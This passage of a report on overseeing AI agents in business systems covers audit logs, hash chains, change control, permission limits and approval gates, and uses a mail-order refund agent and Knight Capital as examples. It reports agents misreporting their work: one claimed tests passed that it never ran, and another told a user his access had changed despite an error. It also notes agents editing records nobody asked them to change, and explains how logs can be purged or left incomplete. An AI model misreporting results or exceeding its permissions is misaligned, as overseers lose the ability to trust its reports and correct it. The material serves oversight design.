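The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. About 118 of the August respondents worked at companies with agents. If both months had random samples of that size, the 95% interval for the drop would run from about 7 to 31 percentage points.

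The mix of respondents also changed, but in a way that should have raised the share willing to skip human review, which instead fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Final decision-makers on AI purchases grew from 44% to 53% of respondents, and they were more willing than the whole sample to skip review in both months, at 88% in July and 61% in August.

The samples may have differed in other ways, though, because each month's respondents were a separate group who chose to take part. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies might change their approval policies within a month, but it is more likely that the August survey reached different companies than that so many adopted the same vendor's tools in that time. However, the share who expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability barely changed, from 31% to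 30%, so the two groups did not differ in every respect.

Some other answers in the series also change sharply from month to month. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) describes a survey of 102 people who worked at organisations with at least 100 employees or consulted for them. The share who considered the price of model use when choosing infrastructure rose from 11% in August to 23% in September. When a survey asks many questions every month, a few answers will change sharply even if the companies have not changed.

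In an earlier round of the reliability survey, two-thirds of companies allowed releases on automated checks alone or were building toward that, although only one in twenty fully trusted those checks, according to Machine Learning Times. If the two-thirds included companies without agents, the comparable August figure would be 47%, not 56%.

Companies had reason to be more cautious. In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test agents before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then failed a customer during the previous year. But half had already reported such a failure in the earlier round, so the problem was already familiar by July. Plumb does not identify a cause for the fall, and the evidence is too weak to establish that companies changed their minds. VentureBeat could find out whether they did by asking the same companies the same question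 each month.

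## What audit logs show and what they leave out

An audit log is firmer evidence than interviews or surveys, which depend on what people remember and choose to tell, because the software writes an entry when a value changes, whether a person or a program changed it. But the entry describes only the change. When a model made the decision, an investigator also needs to know what input it had received, what its instructions were and who had authorized it to act.

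### One refund in the log

Business systems log changes field by field. According to ServiceNow's *Viewing Sys Audit and Audit Relationship Change tables* (2026), each entry holds the table, the field, a key that identifies the record, the user, the old value and the new value. The software also stores the time. Microsoft, whose security software can import change logs from SAP, a large ERP vendor, lists nearly the same fields. If the mail-order company's ERP worked this way, the $84 refund might leave this entry:

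| Column | Value |
|---|---|
| Table | payment |
| Record | PAY-20417 |
| Field | refunded_amount |
| Old value | 0.00 |
| New value | 84.00 |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 10:14:07 |
| User | refund-agent |

A change appears in the audit log only if someone chose to log that field. ServiceNow logs some tables by default, including incident, change and problem, and an administrator must switch on logging for the rest, according to ServiceNow's *Exploring Auditing* (2026). SAP logs only the fields that developers have marked as relevant. Salesforce customers can track up to 20 fields for each type of record and see the history for 18 to 24 months. An extended version described in Salesforce's *Field Audit Trail* covers up to 200 fields and keeps entries until someone deletes them. However, people can read that archive only through a programming interface, so a support employee can't open it from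 the customer's screen.

Even when logging is switched on for a table, ServiceNow's log leaves out changes that arrive through bulk imports and some changes that come from custom pages. ServiceNow gives the example of a record with 132 updates in its history, only seven of which appear in the log. An agent that corrected 500 addresses through a bulk import could therefore leave no entries in the log.

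Administrators can also delete entries. On ServiceNow, anyone with the security administrator role can set the software to purge a table's log after a chosen period, and ServiceNow's *Setup your audit retention* (2026) warns that nobody can restore purged entries. A security administrator who also maintains the refund agent can erase the evidence of its mistakes.

### What the entry leaves out

The sample entry shows that something logged in as "refund-agent" changed an amount from zero to $84. In SAP, the program that makes a change also supplies the user name, which SAP's *Filling the Fields in the Program* defines as the "name of the person who made the change". When an embedded AI acts, no person made the change, and the field holds the name of a service account.

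The entry doesn't identify the model version, so an investigator can't tell whether wrong refunds began after the vendor updated the model. It also omits the agent's instructions, which may have told it to check the order list. Without a record of what the agent read, the investigator can't tell whether it skipped the list or misread it, and the two faults need different fixes. The entry also doesn't record any alternative the agent rejected, such as asking the customer whether she had bought two saucepans.

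*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for actions with a valid login that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. The paper argues that such actions are more dangerous than those with no valid login because they look legitimate. The $84 refund had no individual request to trace. The closest thing to a delegator is the manager who switched the agent on and gave it a $200 limit. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability in advance to roles such as system owners and approvers. Each refund's record could then refer to the manager's standing authorisation.

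An audit log has no entry for an action that never happened. If an agent closes a ticket without paying a refund the company owes, the payment table has no entry for that refund, just as it has none for customers who never complained. Logs also have gaps, so a missing entry may mean either that the action didn't happen or that the software didn't record it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes the same ambiguity in agent traces and suggests that software mark the start and end of each stage of a task. A stage with a start but no end would then be easy to spot.

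### The fields a usable record needs

Several recent proposals list what companies should record about an agent's actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tool calls, their details and results, and the influence of retrieved information. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, adds the authority for each action and the rules the software checked, and requires the trace to distinguish an agent from the user it acts for. Combined and applied to refunds, the proposals suggest these fields:

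| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shared identifier, and the step that led to this one | Which entries belong to the same piece of work? |
| Authorising person or role, and the limits set | On whose authority did the agent act? |
| Agent instance | Which running copy of the agent acted? |
| Model version, instructions and settings | What might have caused the error? |
| Records read, and when | What did the agent have to go on? |
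| Tool calls, their details and the responses | What did the agent ask the software to do, and did it work? |
| Rule checks, including blocked attempts | Did the agent retry after a refusal? |
| Approver, time and what the screen displayed | Did a person judge this exact action? |
| Old and new values, including side effects | What changed? |

One missing field can make an investigation inconclusive, however many entries the log holds. Nian and colleagues prove this for rules that software can check mechanically. A check can find that the action complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. If the rule needs a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the record is always insufficient. Suppose a company requires approval before any refund over $50. Checking this requires the amount, the time of approval and the time of payment. If the approval record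 has only a date, nobody can tell whether a same-day approval came before the payment.

The proof is simple, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge, but it suggests a sensible way to design a log. A company can list its rules and the fields each one needs, then check that some system records those fields. This is more useful than turning on every available log without checking whether the needed fields are there.

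### Joining the records

The fields in the table come from different programs. The ERP records the payment, the agent software records the tool calls, and the ticketing software may record the approval. Investigators often match these records by account and time, but this fails when one agent does several jobs at once.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) shows why an audit log may not be enough to tell which request led to an action. Suppose a manager asks the refund agent to compensate customers for late deliveries while the agent is also handling complaints about duplicate charges. At 10:14, the log shows three refunds from the same account. All three could belong to the manager's request, or only one.

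If none of the fields in an audit log depends on which delegated task each event belongs to, two different assignments of events to tasks can produce exactly the same log, so nobody can work out the true assignment from the log alone. This follows almost directly from the assumption, which fails if the log contains a useful clue, such as a ticket number, as real logs may. The software should record the task when the agent acts, because an investigator may not be able to infer it later.

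A session number is often not enough to link all the actions in a task. An agent that retries a failed step may start a new session, and an agent that hands part of its work to another agent creates a separate one. Mishra and Sharad, who work for the log-analysis company Splunk and its owner Cisco, simulated 100,000 agents and found that the actions under one delegated task fell into a median of 35 disconnected groups in one type of workflow and 55 in another, but a single group in a third type. They chose the settings to stress existing methods, so the figures don't show how often tasks split up this way in practice.

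One proposal is a gateway, software that sits between the agent and its tools. It attaches an identifier for the delegated task to every tool call and links that identifier to a person or service whose login it has verified. If the identifier is missing, the gateway writes "unknown" instead of leaving a blank. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log format that also includes the step that called each agent, so an investigator can follow work passed from one agent to another. According to *AI Identity* (2026), current login standards work well for one such handover but don't preserve the chain after that.

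With a shared identifier, say RQ-5821, the company could bring up everything about the $84 refund in one search:

| Source | Entry under RQ-5821 |
|---|---|
| Ticket | Customer reports a duplicate charge |
| Agent trace | Finds the customer, lists two payments of $84, requests a refund; no request for the order list |
| Approval | An employee approves $84 for PAY-20417 at 10:13:52, 11 seconds after opening the request |
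| ERP audit log | refunded_amount changes from 0.00 to 84.00 at 10:14:07 |
| CRM audit log | Customer status changes to "billing review" at 10:14:09, user "system" |

The likely cause of the error is now visible: neither the agent nor the employee had time or reason to look at the orders. The last row is the hardest to get because a business rule made that change inside the company's software, where the gateway could not detect it. The status change will include the identifier only if someone has set up the rule to copy it. Mishra and Sharad's gateway also misses any action an agent takes without going through it.

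### Making changes to the log detectable

A joined record is good evidence only if nobody has altered it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection: none, logs that accept only additions, logs that link their entries in a hash chain, and logs with digital signatures that outsiders can check.

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of text. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it. A simplified rule might multiply the previous code by 3, add the refund amount and keep the last two digits, starting from a previous code of 0. If someone later changes the first refund from $84 to $48, recalculating the chain gives a first code of 48 instead of 84, and every later code changes too.

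| Refund | Original amount | Original code | Altered amount | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $84 | 84 | $48 | 48 |
| 2 | $30 | 82 | $30 | 74 |
| 3 | $55 | 01 | $55 | 77 |

If he changes only the amount, an auditor who recalculates the first code gets 48 but finds 84 in the log. If he also replaces all the codes, the chain is consistent again but ends in 77, so an auditor who kept a copy of the original final code, 01, will notice the change.

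The toy rule is easy to cheat because a refund of $184 would also produce the code 84. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which finding a second text with the same code is practically impossible. They also calculate the code from the whole entry, including the account and the time.

In a hash-chained audit log, each entry carries a code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code. A valid chain doesn't prove that the entries are true. For example, if the agent software writes "customer confirmed duplicate" when the customer didn't, the chain is still valid. A valid chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because an action that nobody logged leaves no break. Someone could even delete the latest entry, and the remaining chain would still be valid. To detect such a deletion, the company has to regularly store the latest code where the log's administrators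 can't change it.

Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a tool that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, chained records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, a small delay compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. Aegis recorded the program that acted and its session, but not the full chain of people and agents behind the request.

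### The system's record and the agent's account

In an agent trace, software records the tool calls and their results, while the model writes the explanations. In the Thinkingbox test, a bank employee received a message that his access had changed even though the tool response showed an error.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied coding agents' reports using 5,851 sessions of real developers' work, with 355,942 tool calls. They extracted the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final report, and compared them by sorting the steps in all three into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands.

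A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, which partly explains why reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report and asked to list the types of action the agent had taken scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Reports were about equally sparse whether or not developers later had to correct the agent's work, so a sparse report isn't a useful warning sign.

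One measure of how far an agent's report drifts towards its plan is the share of the report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan, minus the share that appear in the same order in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test. It reads the file, edits it and reads it again, but reports that it read the file, edited it and ran the test. All three reported steps match the plan and two match the log, so the score is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

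Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But scores tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55), so a report is least helpful about the order of events when the departure is greatest.

Some agents reported results with no supporting action in the log. One said that all tests passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the logs supported the agents' claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, and the researchers accepted 36%. Because the two sets of verdicts agreed so poorly, the researchers draw no conclusion about how many reports are false. Their data also come entirely from coding, so their findings may not apply to shorter tasks. A refund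 agent that makes three tool calls can easily mention all of them in its report.

A company should label each field in its records as written by the system or by the model. Mishra and Sharad similarly treat anything the agent supplies as an untrusted hint. The distinction matters most for rejected options, which the Singapore Consensus recommends that developers log. The system has a record of the attempt if a gate blocked a tool call, but if the model only writes that it considered asking the customer, the model's statement is the only evidence.

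### What auditors ask for

Anthony (2026), in *NetSuite, AI agents and the new audit assurance gap*, reports on an interview with Josh Robinson, the chief audit executive of Vast Space, which builds space stations. According to the article's summary, data from NetSuite, an ERP product, feeds AI agents "that leave no audit trail". Robinson complains more narrowly that auditors used to see how people reached a judgement from their notes, tick marks, emails and chat messages, and that agents have removed that evidence. He proposes testing each step of an agent's work for completeness and accuracy, as auditors already do with other data. This is one executive's opinion, from a conference run by Workiva, which also sells AI agents, and it isn't evidence that NetSuite fails to log changes.

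COSO, a group of five accounting and auditing bodies, publishes a standard framework for internal controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) advises companies to treat a model's outputs as claims that need evidence, and to keep full audit trails for transactions that software posts unattended.

How much evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI. In COSO's example, software matches accounting entries to supporting documents. If a manager approves the results using only the AI's output, the company is relying on it and should document the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose samples, and keep enough evidence to show that the control works. If an employee repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample, the company may need less. By this test, a reviewer who approves refunds using only the agent's summary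 is relying on the AI. COSO wrote the test for controls over financial reporting, where a single $84 refund hardly matters, though a year of them might.

The PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, has a new rule on electronic evidence from outside a company, such as purchase orders. It applies to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments*. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) explains that auditors must either test whether the company has modified the information or test its controls over handling it. This gives a company good reason to keep the original document when an AI agent copies figures from it into the ERP system, although the rule isn't specific to AI.

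More specific rules may follow. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported in May that auditors, lawmakers and investors had urged the PCAOB to put AI near the top of its agenda. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a COSO member, has added practical tools to its AI auditing framework, according to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026).

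### The costs of a fuller log

Detailed records quickly become too long to read. If each of the large retailer's 2,000 daily refunds produced 88 log entries, as one ticket update did in Gupta and colleagues' test, there would be 176,000 entries a day, and reading them at one second each would take 49 hours. Models can help, as they did in that test, but somebody has to check the models. Logging also slows busy systems, which is why ServiceNow advises customers to track as few fields as possible in its busiest tables.

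Privacy is also a reason to log less. COSO recommends keeping prompts and outputs, but a refund agent's prompts contain customers' names, messages and purchases. A full trace creates a second copy of that data, often accessible to different people. Mishra and Sharad avoid this by logging only which records an agent used, not their contents. An investigator could then see that the agent opened the order list, but not what the list contained at the time.

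A company can use the audit log to recover some of what the agent saw. If the log records changes to orders, the company can work backward from today's order list to the one the agent saw. This works only while the entries exist, so the company should keep both logs for the same period. The law may set a minimum period.

### Turning a log into oversight

A log becomes useful for oversight when software checks it against a rule or another set of records and sends the mismatches to a person. An exception report lists the records that break a rule, such as refunds without approval. Reconciliation compares two sets of records that should agree.

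| Comparison | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Tickets closed as "refunded" and refunds in the ERP | A refund that the agent promised but never made |
| Refunds and approvals | A refund with no approval, or for a different amount |
| Refunds and the bank's list of payments | A payment that went out twice or not at all |
| "Duplicate charge" refunds and warehouse shipments | Two payments for two parcels, so no duplicate |

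Comparing actual figures with expected ones can reveal missing actions, which an audit log can't show by itself. COSO describes a company that used AI to record expected expenses before the invoices arrived. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the AI stopped recording the monthly expense. Employees noticed the gap when they compared that month's costs with the amount they expected. The discovery delayed the month-end accounts and contributed to a correction the following month. The company then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and required a person to investigate unexplained differences above a set limit.

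The software should match individual transactions, not just totals. If the agent fails to pay one customer $84 and pays another $84 twice, the daily total is still correct. Matching transactions by a shared identifier reveals both errors.

The records also need to be independent of the agent. In the saucepan example, the ticket, approval, ERP and bank records all show $84 as the amount the customer should receive, because they all follow from the agent's mistake. The warehouse records don't depend on the agent, and they show that two saucepans left the building.

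Someone has to review the exceptions, and COSO suggests giving reviewers enough context to judge each one and measuring how long exceptions wait. A badly designed comparison can produce more exceptions than reviewers can handle. In another of COSO's examples, a wrong currency setting turned many valid matches into exceptions and delayed the month-end accounts by two days.

The timing of a review determines whether the reviewer can prevent the harm or only repair it. If the mail-order company compares refunds with shipments every evening, before it sends the day's payments to the bank, an employee can cancel the $84 refund and restore the customer's status. If the company waits until the end of the month, the employee has to ask the customer for the money back.

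## What change control and permission limits can prevent

Comparing refunds with shipments every evening finds a wrong refund only after the agent has posted it, but companies can also act earlier. Change management, the procedure for proposing, testing, approving, releasing and reversing changes to a live system, helps keep a faulty agent from going live. Permission limits restrict the damage if one does.

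### One change, step by step

Suppose the mail-order company has learned about the two saucepans and wants to add "Check the order list before you treat a payment as a duplicate" to its refund agent's instructions. The new sentence would go through seven steps.

| Step | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Request | The support manager writes down the new sentence, the reason for it and how to restore the old instructions |
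| Risk class | The administrator classes the change as high-risk because the agent pays out money; a new greeting in the closing email would be low-risk |
| Test | The agent handles 200 old complaints, some of them about repeat orders, in a copy of the ERP and CRM with the same business rules |
| Approval | Someone other than the support manager reads the change and the test results |
| Staged release | The new version handles 5% of complaints and the old version handles the rest |
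| Monitoring | Staff compare wrong refunds, unfinished tickets and tool errors in the two groups |
| Rollback | If the new version does worse, the administrator restores the old instructions, and staff correct its mistakes |

A small first stage limits the damage, but it also takes longer to reveal a problem. At the large retailer, 5% of the 2,000 daily refunds is 100. If the old version gets 2% wrong and the new one 4%, they would average two and four errors a day. But even the old version would make four or more errors on about one day in seven. Over a week, the expected totals are 14 and 28, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. These figures hold only if staff find every error.

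Some evidence supports sorting changes by risk. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, analysed over a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. According to a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), 98.4% of the changes caused no incident, but major changes were twice as likely as standard changes to cause one. Changes were the root cause of 7.4% of customer-facing incidents and 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity.

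### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost over $460 million after an incomplete software release. The software contained no AI, but a company could easily make the same mistakes with an AI agent. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US market regulator, the SEC. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

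Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending small orders once the exchanges had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted filled shares and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

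From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check the installation, and nobody did. Installing it in stages gave little protection, because the programme that used the new code had not yet started. When it did, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into millions of small ones and traded more than 397 million shares.

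Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit did not stop the router from sending orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits, so whoever watched it had to know them already.

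Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders were still arriving with the reused flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. That check looks obvious in hindsight, and the order also lists several other failings. One occurred ten months earlier, when Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data in the live market. Knight corrected that fault without considering how else its systems might send mistaken orders. The mail-order company would make the same mistake if it added its sentence about duplicate payments without looking for other possible faults.

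In its failed rollback, Knight restored one part of a system whose other parts had changed, creating a combination that nobody had tested. A company could do the same with an AI agent by restoring its old instructions while leaving its new tools in place. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) recommends reverting an agent's code, prompts and policies as one unit.

### What counts as a change

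Knight's technicians knew they were changing something, but an agent can start to act differently even when nobody at the company has modified it. For an agent, a change therefore means anything that could make it handle the same request differently or give the same action different effects.

| Event | What could go wrong | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | The agent reads the same instructions differently | Stay on the old version if the vendor allows it, and rerun the saved tests |
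| Someone edits the prompt | A sentence about duplicates makes the agent refuse valid refunds | Test cases that the edit should not affect, as well as those it should |
| The agent gains a tool | An agent that can now edit customer records "corrects" an address nobody asked it to change | Review its permissions again, and test the new tool together with the old ones |
| Another team adds a business rule | A refund now changes the customer's status | Tell the agent's owner, and run the refund tests with the new rule |

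*Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) reports on the AI challenges that seven IT leaders expect in 2027, including model changes and agent permissions. Seven opinions can't show how often a model update causes trouble, but the advice to retest is sound because a model that is better on average may still fail at a task the old one handled.

A company can retest after an update only if it knows about the update. Simmons & Simmons report that the FCA found in 2019 that most firms could not see every change made by third parties. A firm that today rents a model from a software vendor, which may rent it from an AI developer, is in a similar position. It can ask for a contract that requires notice of model updates and a period in which both the old and new versions are available. Without such a contract, it can run a fixed set of tests every night and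 look for unexpected differences in the results.

Prompt edits are easier to track. ServiceNow offers version control for the instructions that its agents send to the model, and users can filter its execution logs by version. An investigator could see whether wrong refunds began with a particular edit. But an administrator can edit a prompt in a minute without writing any code, so a company whose change procedure covers only code will miss the edit.

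An agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time, as in Thinkingbox, so each test needs several runs. Retesting can find faults that an update introduces in known cases, but no set of tests covers everything an agent might do. The company therefore needs permission limits for cases the tests don't cover.

### Who should approve a change

Many companies send significant changes to a change advisory board, whose members come from outside the team that made the change. The best-known evidence against this practice is in *Accelerate* (2019) by DORA, a research group at Google Cloud. DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers, and sorted them into four groups by how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how often changes failed and how quickly they restored service. The lowest group released changes between once a month and once every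 six months, and typically reported that 46–60% of changes caused problems that needed fixing. The typical figure in the other three groups was 0–15%.

In DORA's survey, respondents whose organisation required approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group for software delivery performance. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes. More approvals were linked to larger, less frequent releases, which were in turn linked to more failures.

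The survey can't establish that boards cause poor performance. DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so it probably reached mostly organisations that already knew its methods. The report's 3% margin of error would be valid only for a random sample. Each person answered only once, so the data can't show whether the board or the failures came first. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after bad releases, which would also produce a link between boards and poor performance. Only 12% of respondents were in the lowest group, so at most about three in ten of those with outside approval can have been in it.

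The FCA's review provides some support for formal governance. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had a lower proportion of incidents from changes than firms with newer ones. However, governance covers much more than boards, and firms with older arrangements may differ in other ways. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and the FCA suggested that they might act more like flight controllers, who keep changes from colliding, than like inspectors. Like DORA, the review links frequent releases to fewer incidents and lists heavy reliance on manual review among the practices that contribute to failed changes.

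Change control is useful where different teams own the agents and the business rules. If the accounts team wrote the rule that puts refunded customers under "billing review", a colleague in support could read all of the refund agent's instructions without learning about the rule. Someone has to tell each team about the other's changes. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* keeps this role for change advisory boards, along with decisions that trade speed against business risk.

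DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, supported by automated tests. This satisfies separation of duties because the author can't approve her own change. DORA also recommends flagging high-risk changes for extra scrutiny, because people who review every change the same way have too little time for the ones that need it. Software can enforce some limits regardless of the reviewer's decision. For example, DORA describes a check that blocks any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold. The mail-order company could block any edit that raises the agent's refund ceiling until the finance manager agrees.

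DORA studied changes to software, and its advice may apply only partly to prompts. A programmer can often trace what a line of code will do, but a colleague who reads the instruction "check the order list" can't tell how a model will apply it to 200 complaints. Prompt reviews must therefore rely more on tests, and reviewers may help most by asking which cases the tests leave out.

### Limits on what the agent can do

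Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its job requires. The refund agent needs to read orders and payments and to refund the card used for a payment, but not to pay any other account or edit customer records. Telukunta and colleagues recommend that each agent have its own credentials and that software check them at every tool call. Narrow permissions also limit the harm if an outsider exploits a security weakness in the agent.

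Permissions can also enforce separation of duties. In an example from *CAGE-1*, a finance agent receives a request to pay a known supplier $75,000. The requester may create payments, but company policy requires a finance approver for anything above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but the software sends no instruction to the bank until a finance approver approves it. The agent's memory of earlier payments to this supplier doesn't count as approval.

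When an agent creates a payment, a fixed rule that compares it with the purchase order would be a more independent check than approval by a second agent. The two agents would have separate accounts, but agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and one administrator may control both.

A limit on each transaction does little to limit the total. If a fault made the mail-order company's agent issue a $200 refund every five seconds, it would pay out $144,000 in an hour without exceeding the limit on each one. An hourly cap of $3,000 would stop it after 15 refunds, in a little over a minute. The company also needs a cap per customer or per payment, or the agent could issue a $300 refund in two parts.

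Caps must be enforced automatically, unlike the $2 million limit at Knight. They should also be enforced outside the model, because an agent may overlook a limit in its instructions. Telukunta and colleagues would likewise enforce ceilings on an agent's running time and costs in the gateway between the agent and its tools.

Delaying execution gives people or software time to catch a mistake that no cap would stop. For example, a company can hold the day's refunds until it compares them with shipments in the evening. Customers wait a few hours longer, and the delay is useless if the company skips the comparison.

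Companies can also replace some irreversible operations with reversible ones. An agent that needs to remove a customer's record could mark it as inactive, and an employee could delete it after 30 days. When an action can't be undone, Telukunta and colleagues propose a compensating one, such as a new charge to offset a mistaken refund, though the charge won't restore the customer's goodwill.

A stop switch is the last resort. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of faulty trading, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router. The company should decide in advance who may suspend the refund agent without asking permission and who will finish its half-finished tickets. Suspending the agent's account may not stop payments already waiting to go to the bank. Telukunta and colleagues recommend practicing the stop every quarter and recording how long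 it takes.

### Which actions need an approval gate

A company should use approval gates sparingly because of approval fatigue. Telukunta and colleagues would require prior approval only for high-consequence actions. To help decide which actions warrant a gate, a company can consider whether it could reverse them, how much harm they could do, and whether anyone would notice a mistake in time.

| Action | Reversible? | Possible harm | Would anyone notice in time? | Suitable control |
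|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note to a ticket | Yes | Small | Perhaps not, but it matters little | Log only |
| Refund $84 to the original card | Only by charging the card again | Small | Unlikely, since the customer gains | Evening comparison and a cap |
| Refund $900 | Only by charging the card again | Moderate | Unlikely | Approval gate |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Large | Not until the supplier complains | Approval gate, after a call to the supplier |
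| Email 20,000 customers | No | Large | Yes, but too late | Approval gate, then send in batches |
| Delete customer records | Only from a backup | Large | Perhaps months later | Block the agent from doing it |

Deletion is the clearest case for a ban, and the next section describes an example at the software company PocketOS. A change to the supplier's bank details is easier to misjudge. It looks harmless because restoring the old account number takes seconds, but the next payment may go to the wrong account.

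A company can estimate how large a refund should be before it requires a reviewer's approval. Let p be the share of refunds that are wrong, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, L the loss from an error that nothing else would prevent, and c the cost of a review. Review saves more than it costs if p × d × L is greater than c. Suppose that 2% of refunds are wrong, that each error loses the full refund, and that a two-minute review costs $1 and catches 80% of errors. Review then saves more than it costs, on average, for refunds above $62.50.

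Other controls raise that threshold. If the evening comparison stops nine out of ten wrong refunds, the expected loss falls to a tenth and the threshold rises to $625. Without the comparison, if the agent's error rate falls to 0.1%, the threshold is $1,250. These figures leave out the cost of making customers wait and assume that reviewers stay alert. Because the threshold depends on the agent and the other controls, a company should reconsider its gates whenever either changes.

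### Settings and defaults

In current products, an administrator usually decides when an agent needs approval by choosing a mode. Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* describes an agent for Jira Service Management, a ticketing product. In supervised mode, the agent asks a team member for approval before it acts. In autonomous mode, it acts without asking, although in either mode it waits for a person at some steps. The administrator chooses a mode for each type of request and can change it at any time. For example, a company could let the agent reset passwords by itself but supervise requests for access to the payroll system.

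Other vendors attach the setting to the tool instead, as ServiceNow does with its supervised mode. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, for a software development platform, sorts tools into those that read, write or delete. An administrator can set each tool to run silently, to run only after the user approves, or to be unavailable to the agent. These categories reflect how reversible an action is but not how large it is, since refunds of $20 and $900 are both "write" actions. Sorting by request type has the same weakness, so the company needs a separate rule for amounts.

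Defaults matter because busy administrators may never change them. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes an agent that investigates faults and proposes fixes, with review as the default. Somebody at the company therefore has to decide to turn review off, and the company can ask that person why. If autonomous mode were the default, the agent could act without review even though nobody had chosen that. Microsoft recommends autonomous mode for systems that are not in live use and for trusted recurring tasks. Permissions are set separately from the mode, so an autonomous agent still can't reach resources it has no permission to use.

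A cautious default can also fail. If the agent asks about everything, its users may tire of the prompts and persuade the administrator to switch to autonomous mode for all requests, which would remove every gate with one click. The company should put that switch through change control, with a request, a risk class and an approver other than the person who makes it.

### Giving an agent more autonomy

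CAGE-1 and CASE both propose that companies give an agent more freedom in steps. In CAGE-1's five levels, an agent starts in a sandbox, then retrieves information, then prepares actions for a person to approve, then carries out limited actions alone, and finally runs whole approved workflows under continuous monitoring. CAGE-1 advises most companies to begin with the second and third levels.

CAGE-1 is untested. In the $75,000 example, a table of "observed" differences shows scores rising once the framework's controls are in place. But the report describes its cases as illustrative scenarios, so nobody observed these gains at a real company. Its validation section suggests trying the framework on three to five agents and gives no results.

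The evidence for CASE is more substantial, but most of it concerns the problem CASE is meant to solve. Telukunta and colleagues classified 62 publicly reported agent failures and found that 82% involved more than one of the framework's four layers: the single agent, groups of agents, human supervision and large-scale operations. Language models did the initial classification, and the lead author settled their disagreements. They also examined 22 software tools and 35 companies' deployments. All 35 deployments scored in the lowest maturity band, but the scoring counted any control a company hadn't made public as missing. None of the three studies compares companies that adopted CASE with companies that didn't, so they can't show that it prevents failures.

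CASE's most distinctive proposal is to tie autonomy to an error budget, the number of wrong decisions a company will tolerate in a period. If a share S of N decisions must be correct, the budget is (1 − S) × N. The agent gets more autonomy while plenty of the budget remains and returns to human review as the budget runs out. For the retailer's 2,000 daily refunds, a 99% target would allow 20 errors a day.

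The retailer's agent makes 40 errors a day, which exceeds its error budget, so it should lose some autonomy. But if reviewers caught only half of those errors, they would record 20, just within the budget, and their carelessness would give the agent more autonomy. The retailer would therefore have to count errors by thoroughly rechecking a random sample of refunds, including ones reviewers had already approved.

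## Reported failures in live business systems

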